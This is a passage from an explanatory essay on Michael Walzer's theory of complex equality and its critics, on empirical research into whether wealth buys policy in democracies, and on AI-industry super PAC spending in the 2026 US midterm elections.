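Walzer's alternative was that nobody should receive a good *merely* because she holds some other good, without regard to the meaning of the good she receives. He called the result of following this rule *complex equality*. If citizen X wins an office that citizen Y also wanted, they become unequal in politics. They are not unequal generally, as long as the office does not bring X better medical care, better schools for his children or business opportunities. Walzer followed the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal in using the word *tyranny* for attempts to use an advantage in a sphere where it does not count.

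The word "merely" makes the rule weaker than it may look. The rule allows a rich patient to get treatment because she is ill, and a rich candidate to win because voters find her convincing. But a rich candidate who wins has usually both argued and spent, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether her arguments or her spending persuaded the voters. This makes the rule much harder to apply to most elections than to the bishop who pays for his office.

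Every society enforces part of the rule by forbidding certain trades, which Walzer called *blocked exchanges*. His list for the United States includes:

- human beings, since slavery is illegal
- votes, official decisions and public offices
- verdicts in criminal trials
- freedom of speech, press, religion and assembly, which citizens have without paying for it
- the right to marry, to have children and to leave the country
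- exemption from military service and jury duty
- prizes, divine grace, and love and friendship

Some of these blocks are fairly recent. Walzer discussed the draft law of 1863, which let a man avoid fighting in the American Civil War by paying $300. Riots broke out in New York that summer, and Congress largely abolished the payment the following year.

He also listed things that officials may not do with political power, including enslaving citizens, controlling marriages or religious practice, confiscating property arbitrarily and interfering with a free press. He therefore objected to conversion in both directions. In his view, a minister who uses his office to get rich does the same kind of wrong as a rich man who buys a ministry.

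In the chapter *Money and Commodities*, Walzer argued that we should ask what money can buy before asking how to distribute it, because the importance of having money depends on what it can buy. It did not trouble him that one person owns a yacht and another doesn't. He thought that if a society could completely prevent people from turning money into political influence, it might not need to limit fortunes. But in practice money gets through all the boundaries set around it, so he also supported redistribution. The philosopher Christopher Freiman has since drawn on Walzer in the debate over capping wealth.

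Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argues that Walzer misunderstood money and was wrong to classify goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for it. Walzer's own rule partly supports this criticism. A citizen who trades her vote for a promise of marriage receives no money, but she seems to misuse the vote just as badly as one who sells it for cash. Walzer also blocked what he called "desperate exchanges", such as a hungry worker's agreement to work fourteen hours a day. The pressure on the worker makes that agreement wrong, and the meaning of labour has little to do with it.

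### Pullman, Illinois

George Pullman, who made his fortune from railway sleeping cars, built a town for his workers south of Chicago in the 1880s. His company owned the houses, the shops, the library, the theatre and the church. Residents could rent their homes but not buy them, and the company made the rules they lived by. In 1894 it cut wages without cutting rents, and its workers went on strike. Four years later the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered the company to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing.

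Pullman governed the town because he owned what its residents depended on. He had not bought a political office or broken any rule against bribery. Buying a house is an ordinary purchase, but a man who owns every house, street and shop also gets to make decisions that Americans expect townspeople to make for themselves. Walzer concluded that this kind of ownership is a form of government and therefore belongs in the sphere of politics, where the people subject to decisions should help make them.

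Walzer then applied the same reasoning to factories. Pullman told a visiting journalist that he governed his people as a man governs his house, his store or his workshop. Most Americans would reject this comparison as a defence of owning a town, and Walzer asked why they accept the same kind of authority in a workshop. Pullman had invested in the town too and could have lost his money, so investment and risk cannot explain the difference. Nor can consent, because the residents had chosen to move there much as workers choose to take a job.

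In an earlier *Dissent* essay, *Town Meetings & Workers' Control*, Walzer presented the case for socialism as an extension of the case for democracy. In *Michael Walzer, Industrial Democracy, and Complex Equality*, Mayer (2001) considers the distribution of power at work the most pervasive injustice that *Spheres of Justice* identifies.

The analogy has limits, because someone who fell out with Pullman could lose her job, home and church at once, whereas a factory worker who resigns usually keeps the other two. Walzer did not want to treat every important business decision as political. The blog post *Spheres of Justice #12* (merjet46, 2019) reports that he would let a private firm move elsewhere without a public decision, because its relations with its customers are more like brief encounters. Ownership seems to become government only when people depend heavily on what is owned and cannot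 easily leave. This is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp boundary between a landlord who owns one house and one who owns the town.

### Could the same people win everywhere?

Arneson points out that even if a society followed Walzer's rule perfectly, the same people might come top in every sphere, each time for the right reasons, and the same people might come bottom. The gap between top and bottom in each sphere might also be enormous. He says this is equality only "in a Pickwickian sense", meaning that Walzer is not using the word in its usual sense.

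Walzer anticipated the objection and gave two replies in the book. He predicted "many small inequalities", with different groups ahead in different spheres. He also wrote that if the same people did win in every sphere, this would strongly suggest that a society of equals was not a real possibility. Arneson answers that nothing in the theory keeps the inequalities small, and that markets clearly tend to produce large ones. He also thinks the second reply shows that Walzer must have had some other kind of equality in mind, because the society Walzer was imagining has complex equality by definition and yet may fail to be a society of equals.

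The more closely success in one sphere goes with success in others, the more often the same people win. In a city of 100,000 people, if success in wealth, education and politics were unrelated, about 100 people would be in the top tenth for all three. If the three always went together, the same 10,000 people would be in the top tenth for each and would form a ruling class.

Walzer later made a "democratic wager" that the truth is nearer to the first case. Reiner explains why. People differ in intelligence, strength, artistic creativity, endurance, psychological insight, compassion and much else, and it would be surprising if all these talents were distributed in the same way. People also want different things, from political power to leisure to sailing boats. Some goods, such as medical care, should not depend on talent at all.

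These are reasonable grounds for thinking that natural gifts are scattered. But children of educated parents tend to do well at school, and employers hire people with good qualifications because qualifications are relevant to the job. The same children can therefore go on to earn more without anyone breaking Walzer's rule. Walzer acknowledged that goods convert in "subtle and indirect" ways across lines of class and race. His wager is about a society where such conversion has stopped, and he did not show how to stop it when there is a good reason for every step.

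David Miller, a British political theorist, defended complex equality in *Pluralism, Justice, and Equality* (1995), which he edited with Walzer, and interpreted it as equality of status. If one woman is the richest, another is the best scholar and a third holds office, nobody can say which of them is superior overall unless there is an accepted way to weigh these rankings against one another. Without one, they can treat one another as equals even though they are unequal in every sphere. Miller also thought that equal citizenship has to support this equality of status, because citizenship gives everyone one important position in common.

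His defence answers the charge that complex equality is not a kind of equality. It also makes sense of Walzer's second reply, because "a society of equals" can mean a society of people with equal status. But it leaves complex equality as a means to equal status, which works only if people's rankings differ from sphere to sphere. Walzer seems to have recognised the risk that they might not. In *Response*, his own contribution to the collection, Walzer (1995) reconsidered the danger of complex inequality and the central role of democratic citizenship.

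The objection about the size of the gaps is less damaging in principle, since Walzer did not mind how many yachts anyone owned. But it matters a great deal in practice, because a person with a thousand times the average income has more to gain from using money to get advantages in other spheres, and far more money to spend on trying.

### Dominance without domination

Walzer claimed that domination would be impossible under complex equality. Arneson denies that dominance and domination are so closely connected. On his definition, one person dominates another when she controls much of the other's life, the other has no such control over her, and the other has good reason to find this control degrading or oppressive. Such control can exist entirely within one sphere. A feudal lord ruled his serfs according to what people at the time understood lordship to be. A husband may dominate his wife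 within the family, and a manager may dominate his staff within the firm, without using an advantage from another sphere.

One reply is that freedom from domination was Walzer's aim all along. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, interprets complex equality as an equal share of a single good, liberty. He compares Walzer with the philosopher Philip Pettit, who understands liberty as protection from other people's arbitrary interference. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", citizens are free when they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Knoll finds the same idea in the preface where Walzer writes that people are equals when nobody possesses or controls the means of domination.

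Knoll explains convincingly what Walzer wanted, but Arneson objected that keeping spheres separate does not achieve it. The example of Pullman suggests a partial answer. A worker whose boss is also her landlord and shopkeeper risks almost everything by disobeying him. If three different people hold those positions, the boss has authority over her only at work, and she can quarrel with him without losing her home. So stopping one good from buying another limits how far domination can spread and what people risk by resisting it. It does not stop a boss from bullying her at work, and to object to that, Walzer needed his separate claim that power in a factory is political.

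Large inequalities can also exist without domination. Arneson mentions the gap between the richest people in rich countries and the poorest people in poor ones, who live too far apart for the rich to control the poor personally. Anyone troubled by that gap must have an objection to inequality besides Walzer's.

### Whose meanings?

Walzer's theory depends on goods having meanings that a society shares, and he accepted the unattractive consequences of this. He imagined an Indian village where everyone accepts the caste system, so birth determines a person's work, marriage and standing. Goods there do not have separate meanings, and he conceded that justice in such a village would support inequality. According to Reiner, critics reply that such shared beliefs may themselves result from domination and so have no moral force.

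Arneson gives a less remote example, from Andrew Walder's research on Chinese factories under communism. Party officials handed out scarce consumer goods at the workplace and favoured workers who supported the party line. According to the people Walder interviewed, employees did not generally consider this illegitimate. Workers were getting consumer goods in exchange for political loyalty, and a theory based on local meanings seems to give no grounds for objecting. Shared meanings can also rule out a remedy for inequality. Americans tend to think jobs and university places should go to the best qualified, so Walzer's rule would count against affirmative action even if it made incomes more equal.

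In modern democracies, a more common worry is that people do not agree in the first place. Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book for *The New York Review of Books*, argued that political disputes rarely start from a shared understanding of how to distribute something. Americans argue about medical care because they disagree on whether it should depend on need or on the ability to pay. In *The Limits of Complex Equality*, Mullenix (1984) criticizes Walzer for taking too little account of social diversity and offering no clear method for resolving conflicts. The sociologist Steven Lukes, in a chapter of *Walzer and Justice* (2025), asks whether shared understandings still exist.

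Reiner defends Walzer by distinguishing the meaning of a good from people's opinions about how to distribute it. On his reading, Walzer claimed that Americans share a commitment to long life and the avoidance of suffering, not that they agree about health insurance. This commitment was weaker in earlier societies with a stronger belief in the afterlife. Walzer thought it implies free care for the sick. To refute him, a critic would have to show either that Americans lack the commitment or that it is compatible with selling medicine like any other commodity.

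The second of these does not look very difficult. Someone can value a long life and still think people should pay for their own treatment, just as she can value food and expect people to pay for it. A shared meaning deep enough for nearly everyone to accept may be too general to settle who gets what.

Cohen (1986) poses a related dilemma in his review of *Spheres of Justice*. If we learn what a society values from its current practices, we have no basis for criticising those practices. If its values can differ from its practices, we need some other evidence of what those values are. Georgia Warnke, a philosopher who studies interpretation, compares social practices with texts in *Justice and Interpretation* (1992). Like a novel, a practice can support several good readings, so careful interpretation may leave a society with more than one defensible view of what its goods mean.

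Disputes about money in politics fit this pattern. Hardly anyone in a democracy defends the sale of votes or official decisions, so Walzer's objection to those sales is well supported. People also broadly agree that power should go to those who persuade their fellow citizens. But they disagree about whether paying for political advertisements is a way of persuading people or of buying the result, and both sides can appeal to the same understanding of political power.

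Walzer wrote that when people disagree about what a good means, a just society provides channels for expressing the disagreement and procedures for settling it, and may try alternative ways of distributing the good. This is sensible advice about medical care, but it works less well for political influence, because the channels include elections, legislatures and newspapers. If wealth already strongly influences these, the procedure for deciding whether money may buy influence will favour the wealthy.

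*The Adjudicating Citizen* (1999) proposes reversing the order of the argument. Citizens would draw the boundaries so as to achieve complex equality, instead of working them out from the meanings of goods and hoping that equality follows. Even if they could not agree on what political power means, they would have a reason to block the purchase of influence, because they are equal members of one society. That reason brings Walzer's position much closer to Rawls's.

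## Does wealth buy policy in existing democracies?

Rawls and Walzer both assume that wealth turns into political influence unless something stops it. The most common way to test this is to compare what citizens at different income levels want with what politicians then do.

In *Unequal Democracy* (2008), the political scientist Larry Bartels compared US senators' votes in the late 1980s and early 1990s with surveys of their constituents, whom he divided into three income groups. Senators' votes were closest to the views of the richest third, and the views of the poorest third had no visible effect. This evidence now looks weaker. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), Peter Enns notes that Bartels found no clear gap between income groups in the House of Representatives. Bhatti and Erikson repeated the Senate analysis with two much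 larger surveys and also found no clear gap. In California, Brunner and colleagues compared legislators' votes on 77 issues with residents' votes on the same proposals, and found that legislators represented the poorest and richest neighbourhoods about equally well.

### Whose support predicts a new policy?

The best-known study is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens had collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. He and his assistants then checked whether the government made the change within four years, and counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

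Support among middle-income people predicts fairly well by itself whether a proposal is adopted, and so does support among the affluent, meaning people at the 90th percentile of income. But the two groups often agree, so these results don't show which group politicians follow. Gilens and Page therefore put both groups and the interest groups into one statistical model. In effect, the model compares proposals that had the same support from the affluent and the same support from interest groups, to see whether those with more middle-income support were more likely to be adopted. It then does the same for the affluent and for interest groups, each time holding support from the other two constant. The estimates below are all on the same scale.

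| Whose position | Estimated effect by itself | Estimated effect with the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The effect of middle-income opinion almost disappears. With the other two factors held at neutral, a proposal had about an 18 percent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45 percent if four in five did. The chance stayed near 30 percent however many middle-income citizens favoured it.

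Business groups together had nearly twice the estimated effect of mass-based groups such as unions, mainly because about twice as many of them were active on each issue. An individual business group had about as much influence as an individual mass-based group.

The three factors in the model together account for only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. American institutions also make any policy change difficult. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a new policy, it passed only about 43 percent of the time. So when the public doesn't get what it wants, the reason is not always that richer people wanted something else.

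### When the rich and the middle agree

Critics replied that the two groups rarely want different things. Enns used a slightly larger version of the same data in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) and found that support among affluent and middle-income people differed by 10 percentage points or less on 82 percent of its 1,836 questions. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, and that the rich got their way on 53 percent of those.

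Enns added that the middle can be well represented even where the groups' levels of support differ. Suppose 40 percent of the affluent and 52 percent of the middle want a higher minimum wage, while 60 and 72 percent want more money for schools. The gap is 12 points on both proposals, but both groups prefer the school money. A politician who listened only to the affluent would therefore still give priority to what the middle wants most. Enns calls this "coincidental representation".

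Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that large differences in influence remain. He also found that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this finding rests on 5.1 percent of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 policies would have turned out differently between 1981 and 2004.

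Twenty policies could still matter a lot. Gilens and Page list tax policy, trade restrictions and corporate regulation among the subjects on which the affluent and the middle disagree. Pointing out that the two groups often agree is also a poor answer to Rawls, whose guarantee concerns the chance to *influence* policy. A bus driver who gets the school funding she wants only because richer people want it too has had no influence. But the replies show that most policy would be much the same if politicians followed the middle instead of the affluent.

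### A flaw in the method

In earlier work, Gilens tried to separate the influence of the poor from that of the affluent by keeping only the 723 proposals on which support at the 10th and 90th income percentiles differed by more than 10 percentage points. Among these proposals, support among the poor had an estimated effect of 0.02 on adoption, and support among the affluent 0.46. Enns's 2026 article makes a more serious objection, arguing that discarding the other proposals can itself produce this result. An invented example with four proposals shows how.

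| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 45% |

The rich like proposals A and B more than the poor do, and the poor like C and D more than the rich do. B has 20 points more support than A among both rich and poor, and its chance of adoption is 10 points higher. The same is true of D compared with C. But if a researcher pools all four proposals and fits a line relating adoption to support, the line rises for the rich and is flat for the poor. The poor seem to have no influence because the pair they like less happens to pass more easily. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within each of two groups vanishes in the combined data.

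To test whether this could explain Gilens's result, Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which rich and poor had equal influence, then applied Gilens's method to them. The typical estimates were -0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's. When Enns corrected for the paradox in the real data, the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

This doesn't prove that the poor have equal influence. When Enns simulated a world in which policy followed only the affluent, the corrected method still showed the poor having influence, because the two groups' opinions are too similar to separate their effects. The correlation between the opinions of the affluent and the middle is 0.94, where 1 would mean that their support always rises and falls together.

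The 2014 model kept all the proposals, so it avoids this error, but it has a related problem. Gilens and Page adjusted for errors shared across the income groups' survey estimates, which lowered the correlation between the affluent and the middle to 0.78 and made the groups easier to separate. Nobody knows how large the adjustment should be, and Enns shows that the results depend heavily on it. He concludes that these data cannot establish whose preferences policy follows.

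The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion very much, in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires ..."?* (2026). Even after the correction, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to become law. Enns replied that this may not be an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, 17 percent of them and 6 percent of the poor favoured cutting Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, by $700 million. If that gap in support made a cut more likely, it helped a measure that about five in six affluent people opposed. He suggested that business groups, politicians or the very rich may have wanted such policies.

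Gelman also asked whether people hadn't always taken "politicians listen to rich people, not you" as a relative claim. He seems right about the relative claim, since nothing in Enns's article shows that influence is equal. But many readers took it literally to mean that ordinary citizens have almost no influence, and that claim no longer has good support.

### Teachers and billionaires

The "affluent" in these studies are not very rich. Gilens and Page put the group's household income at about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn about that much together. Some political networks of the very rich can require members to donate more each year than such a couple earns.

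Gilens and Page used the affluent as a stand-in for the wealthy, and thought this would make them underestimate the power of the wealthy. They cited a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, in which the views of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. Enns also suspects that the very rich have undue influence, but he rejects the substitution because nobody has measured that influence with these data.

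If two teachers have more influence than two cashiers, they probably didn't buy it. They may vote more often, know more about politics or resemble their representatives. These advantages may well violate Rawls's guarantee, but most people worry about something very different, a billionaire who spends money to get a law changed. The most famous evidence for that worry is about people like the two teachers rather than billionaires.

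### Europe, where campaigns cost less

Policy also favors the better-off in countries where elections are cheap and parties get public funds, which suggests that campaign money is not the main cause of unequal influence. In *Not Just Money* (2021), Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer studied Germany using several hundred survey questions on policy from 1980 to 2013. They found that policy followed the opinions of better-off Germans and had no positive relation to those of the poor. Schakel (2021) found a similar gap in the Netherlands, as did Mathisen (2022) in Norway.

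Newer comparisons reach more cautious conclusions. Persson and Sundell's cross-national study, *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), finds that policy is slightly closer to the preferences of the rich. Enns lists several studies, including European ones by Elkjær and others, in which the gap depends on the issue or the party in power, and in which policy is sometimes closest to the preferences of people with middle or even low incomes. He also criticises Schakel and Mathisen for restricting their data as Gilens did, which may account for some of the European gap.

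If the rest of it is real, something other than donations must be causing it, possibly differences in turnout. Ian Shapiro, in *Inequality and Democracy*, explains that when poor people vote less, candidates looking for the median voter have less reason to serve them. Poor older people are a partial exception, because they vote at high rates and share universal programmes with better-off pensioners.

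Another explanation is the leverage that investors have over governments. *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy* (Ansell and Samuels, 2018) summarises a well-known argument by Przeworski and Wallerstein that even left-wing governments hold taxes down, because public revenue depends on whether private investors choose to invest. Neither explanation requires the wealthy to buy policy, so both would still apply if donations were banned.

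Wealth may also affect which proposals governments consider. Queralt and González-Ricoy cite research by Epp and Borghetto, who argue that European legislatures moved away from redistribution and the social safety net as inequality grew. Studies of responsiveness can miss this because they start from proposals that pollsters chose to ask about. The shift may reflect the influence of the rich, but a legislature's agenda can change for many reasons, and Epp and Borghetto's evidence does not isolate that influence.

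### Do unequal countries become less democratic?

Ansell and Samuels asked whether inequality damages democracy's basic rules, such as free elections and the right to organise an opposition. They followed at least about 100 countries from 1960 onwards, comparing each with itself over time. They measured inequality in income, land and wealth, and used three standard ratings of democracy. In their main analyses, no kind of inequality had a statistically significant effect on any rating five years later.

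A 10-point rise in income inequality on a 100-point scale is a large change for any one country. For countries that stayed democratic, Ansell and Samuels's estimates rule out an average fall of much more than half a point after such a rise, on a democracy rating that runs from -10 to 10. Richer countries are a small exception, where the same rise goes with a fall of about 0.4 points. When the sample includes countries that slid back towards dictatorship, the estimate is much less precise, and a fall of more than two points remains possible. Ansell and Samuels therefore have better evidence about gradual decline than about collapse. Shapiro likewise finds the effect of inequality on democracy's survival hard to pin down, and notes that democracy has lasted in very unequal countries such as South Africa and Brazil.

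Wealth may still have political influence. Ansell and Samuels write that wealth can become political power under democracy, and they use this to explain their result. If the rich can protect their property within democratic rules, they have little reason to attack those rules. A country could therefore receive the top score for its elections and still fail Rawls's test.

### What do campaign money and lobbying buy?

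Candidates who spend more tend to win, but donors like to back likely winners, so this is weak evidence that spending wins votes. In a 1994 study, the economist Steven Levitt addressed this problem by comparing US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so their appeal stayed roughly constant while their spending changed. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. Money probably matters more for candidates whom few voters know, and a candidate who cannot raise any may never reach the ballot. But candidates with rich backers can still lose. Gelman mentions the recent New York mayoral election, which Andrew Cuomo lost despite the support of wealthy donors.

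The evidence that money helps donors get access to officials is much better. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2015), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members, all of them donors. The organisation told randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew that donors were coming. Because the offices were chosen at random, knowing about the donations must explain the difference. The experiment did not test whether such meetings change how legislators vote.

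Studies of votes in Congress find much less influence. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed about 40 of them in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In roughly three out of four, contributions had no significant effect on how legislators voted, or had the opposite of the expected effect. Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes any remaining effect hard to interpret. Gilens and Page also mention Fred McChesney's suggestion that politicians sometimes threaten an industry to extract contributions from it.

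Lobbying probably has more effect on law than donations do. Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues in Congress on which interest groups were active, and found a modest tendency for outcomes to favour the side with more resources. The advantage may be modest because there is often money on both sides, and because blocking a change is easier than making one. Interest groups were active on 1,357 proposals in Gilens's data, and on 55 percent of these, most of the active groups opposed the change.

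Lobbying can be profitable even when it has little effect on whether a policy passes. In a 2016 study of American energy legislation, Karam Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment only very slightly, but so much money depended on the policies that the average return on lobbying was over 130 percent. Influence is probably greatest over narrow policies, such as a tax break for one company, which may face no organised opponent and attract no press coverage. Pollsters rarely ask about such policies either, so Gilens and Page think their data miss many of the cases in which an interest group gets its way.

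### Can wealth change what people want?

Gilens and Page acknowledge that we can learn little from their results about the power to shape what the public wants. This gap is serious. Rich and middle-income people might agree so often partly because the rich have influenced what middle-income people think. If so, wealth would have helped produce the agreement that Enns treats as good news for middle-income people.

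Shapiro's example is the estate tax, a federal tax on large inheritances that Congress voted to repeal in 2001. Polls in the late 1990s had shown about 70 percent support for repeal, although very few families would ever pay the tax. Activist think tanks and campaigns spend large sums on arguments and mobilisation in such disputes. But Shapiro also notes that the polls asked about repeal in isolation and that most voters did not feel strongly about it. So the case may show how easily a committed minority can win when the majority is only mildly interested, but it doesn't establish that money created the public support for repeal.

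Research on the media gives firmer evidence, because owners expand into some places before others, which lets researchers compare them. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared American towns that got Rupert Murdoch's conservative news channel before the 2000 election with towns that got it later. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican vote for president by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it. Martin and McCrain (2019) found that after Sinclair, a large broadcasting company, bought local television stations, the stations covered local politics less and national politics more, and their coverage moved to the right. This resembles the developer who buys a newspaper and stops sending a reporter to planning meetings, although Sinclair may have been trying to save money as much as to influence anyone.

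The evidence that wealth can be converted into political power is therefore strongest for lawmaking, but only for part of the process. Donations get donors access to policymakers, and lobbying can yield large returns on narrow provisions that few others are watching. It is much less certain that the rich determine policy on the large questions that pollsters ask about. The evidence on votes is good, but the effects are mostly small, at least in contests where voters already know the candidates. The evidence is weakest for public opinion. Particular media owners have changed coverage and moved some votes, but nobody has measured how far wealth shapes what a whole public wants or never thinks to ask for.

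## What did AI money buy in American politics in 2025 and 2026?

The US midterm elections of November 2026 test how far people can turn wealth from AI into political influence. AI investors and executives put tens of millions of dollars into campaigns to shape the laws that govern their industry. Most of the money went through *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The industry was split over regulation, so some of its donors spent against each other.

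### Two networks

Leading the Future, the larger network, launched in August 2025. Its main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses official election filings. All but about half a million dollars came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

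The network wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override stricter state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China. Leading the Future spends through Think Big in Democratic races and through American Mission in Republican ones. Its founders copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to Molly White's *Leading the Future* in Citation Needed.

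Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. The network wants stronger safeguards for AI and does not want Washington to block state laws without adequate federal protections. In February 2026 Anthropic, an AI company whose founders had left OpenAI after disagreements over safety, announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. According to WYSU (2026), Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while politicians made AI policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network's main super PAC. Critics mentioned in Citation Needed's *Public First* suspect that Anthropic favours policies that would help its business.

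Public First Action may not spend Anthropic's gift on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Yet by the end of September, the nonprofit had given about $15 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, according to Transformer. It could do this without breaking Anthropic's condition because it has other donors, and it claimed in June to have raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). But the condition probably makes little practical difference, because a group can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns if Anthropic pays for its other work.

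### Where the money went

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker, as cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that all sides raised more than $16 billion for the elections, so the AI spending equaled about half of one percent of that total. But the AI money was concentrated. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. More than $20 million also went to state-level races, mostly from Meta and Google, according to research cited by the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

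Some of the spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, describes how the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. American Mission paid one of them, Summit Ridge Media Group, for services ranging from advertisements to consulting, and Think Big used another, Lantern Production Consultants. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained in May that this hides which firms did the work, information that committees must disclose. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which would have to rule on the complaint, did not have enough members to do so.

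The Delaware companies may hide who received the money. Voters often cannot see who gave it either, because each network has a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Public First Action lists transparency as one of its policy aims, but it declined to discuss its donors with Transformer for the article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

### The fight over Alex Bores

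Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary usually decides who gets the seat. Leading the Future tried to defeat him and Public First tried to elect him.

Published totals for the race differ by several million dollars, mainly because they include different groups. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted every AI super PAC she classed as pro-safety. Sledge counted only the two main networks and found $21.3 million.

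| Count | For Bores | Against Bores | Groups included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from filings up to December | $15.0 million | $8.2 million | The two networks |
| Citation Needed | $13.2 million | $8.2 million | The two networks |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | Pro-safety super PACs generally, and Leading the Future |

Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and that amount is hardly disputed. The best figure for Public First's support for him is the $15 million in the most recent filings, which brings the two networks' total to about $23 million. Sledge's lower total is close to the sum of the figures from Citation Needed, though the reason for the $1.8 million gap between the two trackers is unclear. Spending by other groups accounts for much of Rogelberg's higher figure. Two of them, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC,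 had spent about $2.5 million for Bores by 4 June, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

The committees' FEC reports show that Bores's supporters spent late. Two weeks before the vote, Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed about $6.5 million in spending on the race so far, while Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed $3.9 million. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supported Bores, reported another $11 million or so after that date.

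Bores came a close second in a field of five to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won with 39 percent of the vote. At his victory party Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". But he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he promised to pursue much the same agenda on AI as Bores.

The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the winner, Lasher, also wanted to regulate AI. He shared Public First's aims but owed it nothing. It is hard to tell whether the $8 million made any difference. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was expected to win anyway and that Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor, put $10 million behind him. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and a person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale, according to a news report republished by Encode AI.

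### The results in November

The network spent more to support Darline Graham, the Republican senator for South Carolina, than it spent on any other candidate in a contested general election. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million by Stan's account, and other counts range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

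Other AI money did little better in close races. The 4 November results in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) show that Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million on the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and $810,000 on Senator Susan Collins in Maine. Both lost. Public First spent $960,000 to help a Republican win his primary in Alabama, but he lost the general election. It did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost his seat.

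Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, Stan reports. These votes are better evidence of what people think about the industry than the Senate races, because the measures dealt only with AI infrastructure. But they are weak evidence of what people think about federal AI law, because someone may vote against a data centre in her own county and have no view on whether Congress should override the states.

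### What the losses can show

The losses show that even several million dollars of AI money could not guarantee a candidate a seat, but the money may still have had an effect. Graham might have lost by more without it, and she lost in a bad year for her party, when Democrats also won Senate races in Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Texas.

The networks' victories are just as hard to interpret. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But groups like this mostly support incumbents, who usually win, and that can greatly inflate their records. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates, for example, won all 74 of the races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were really competitive.

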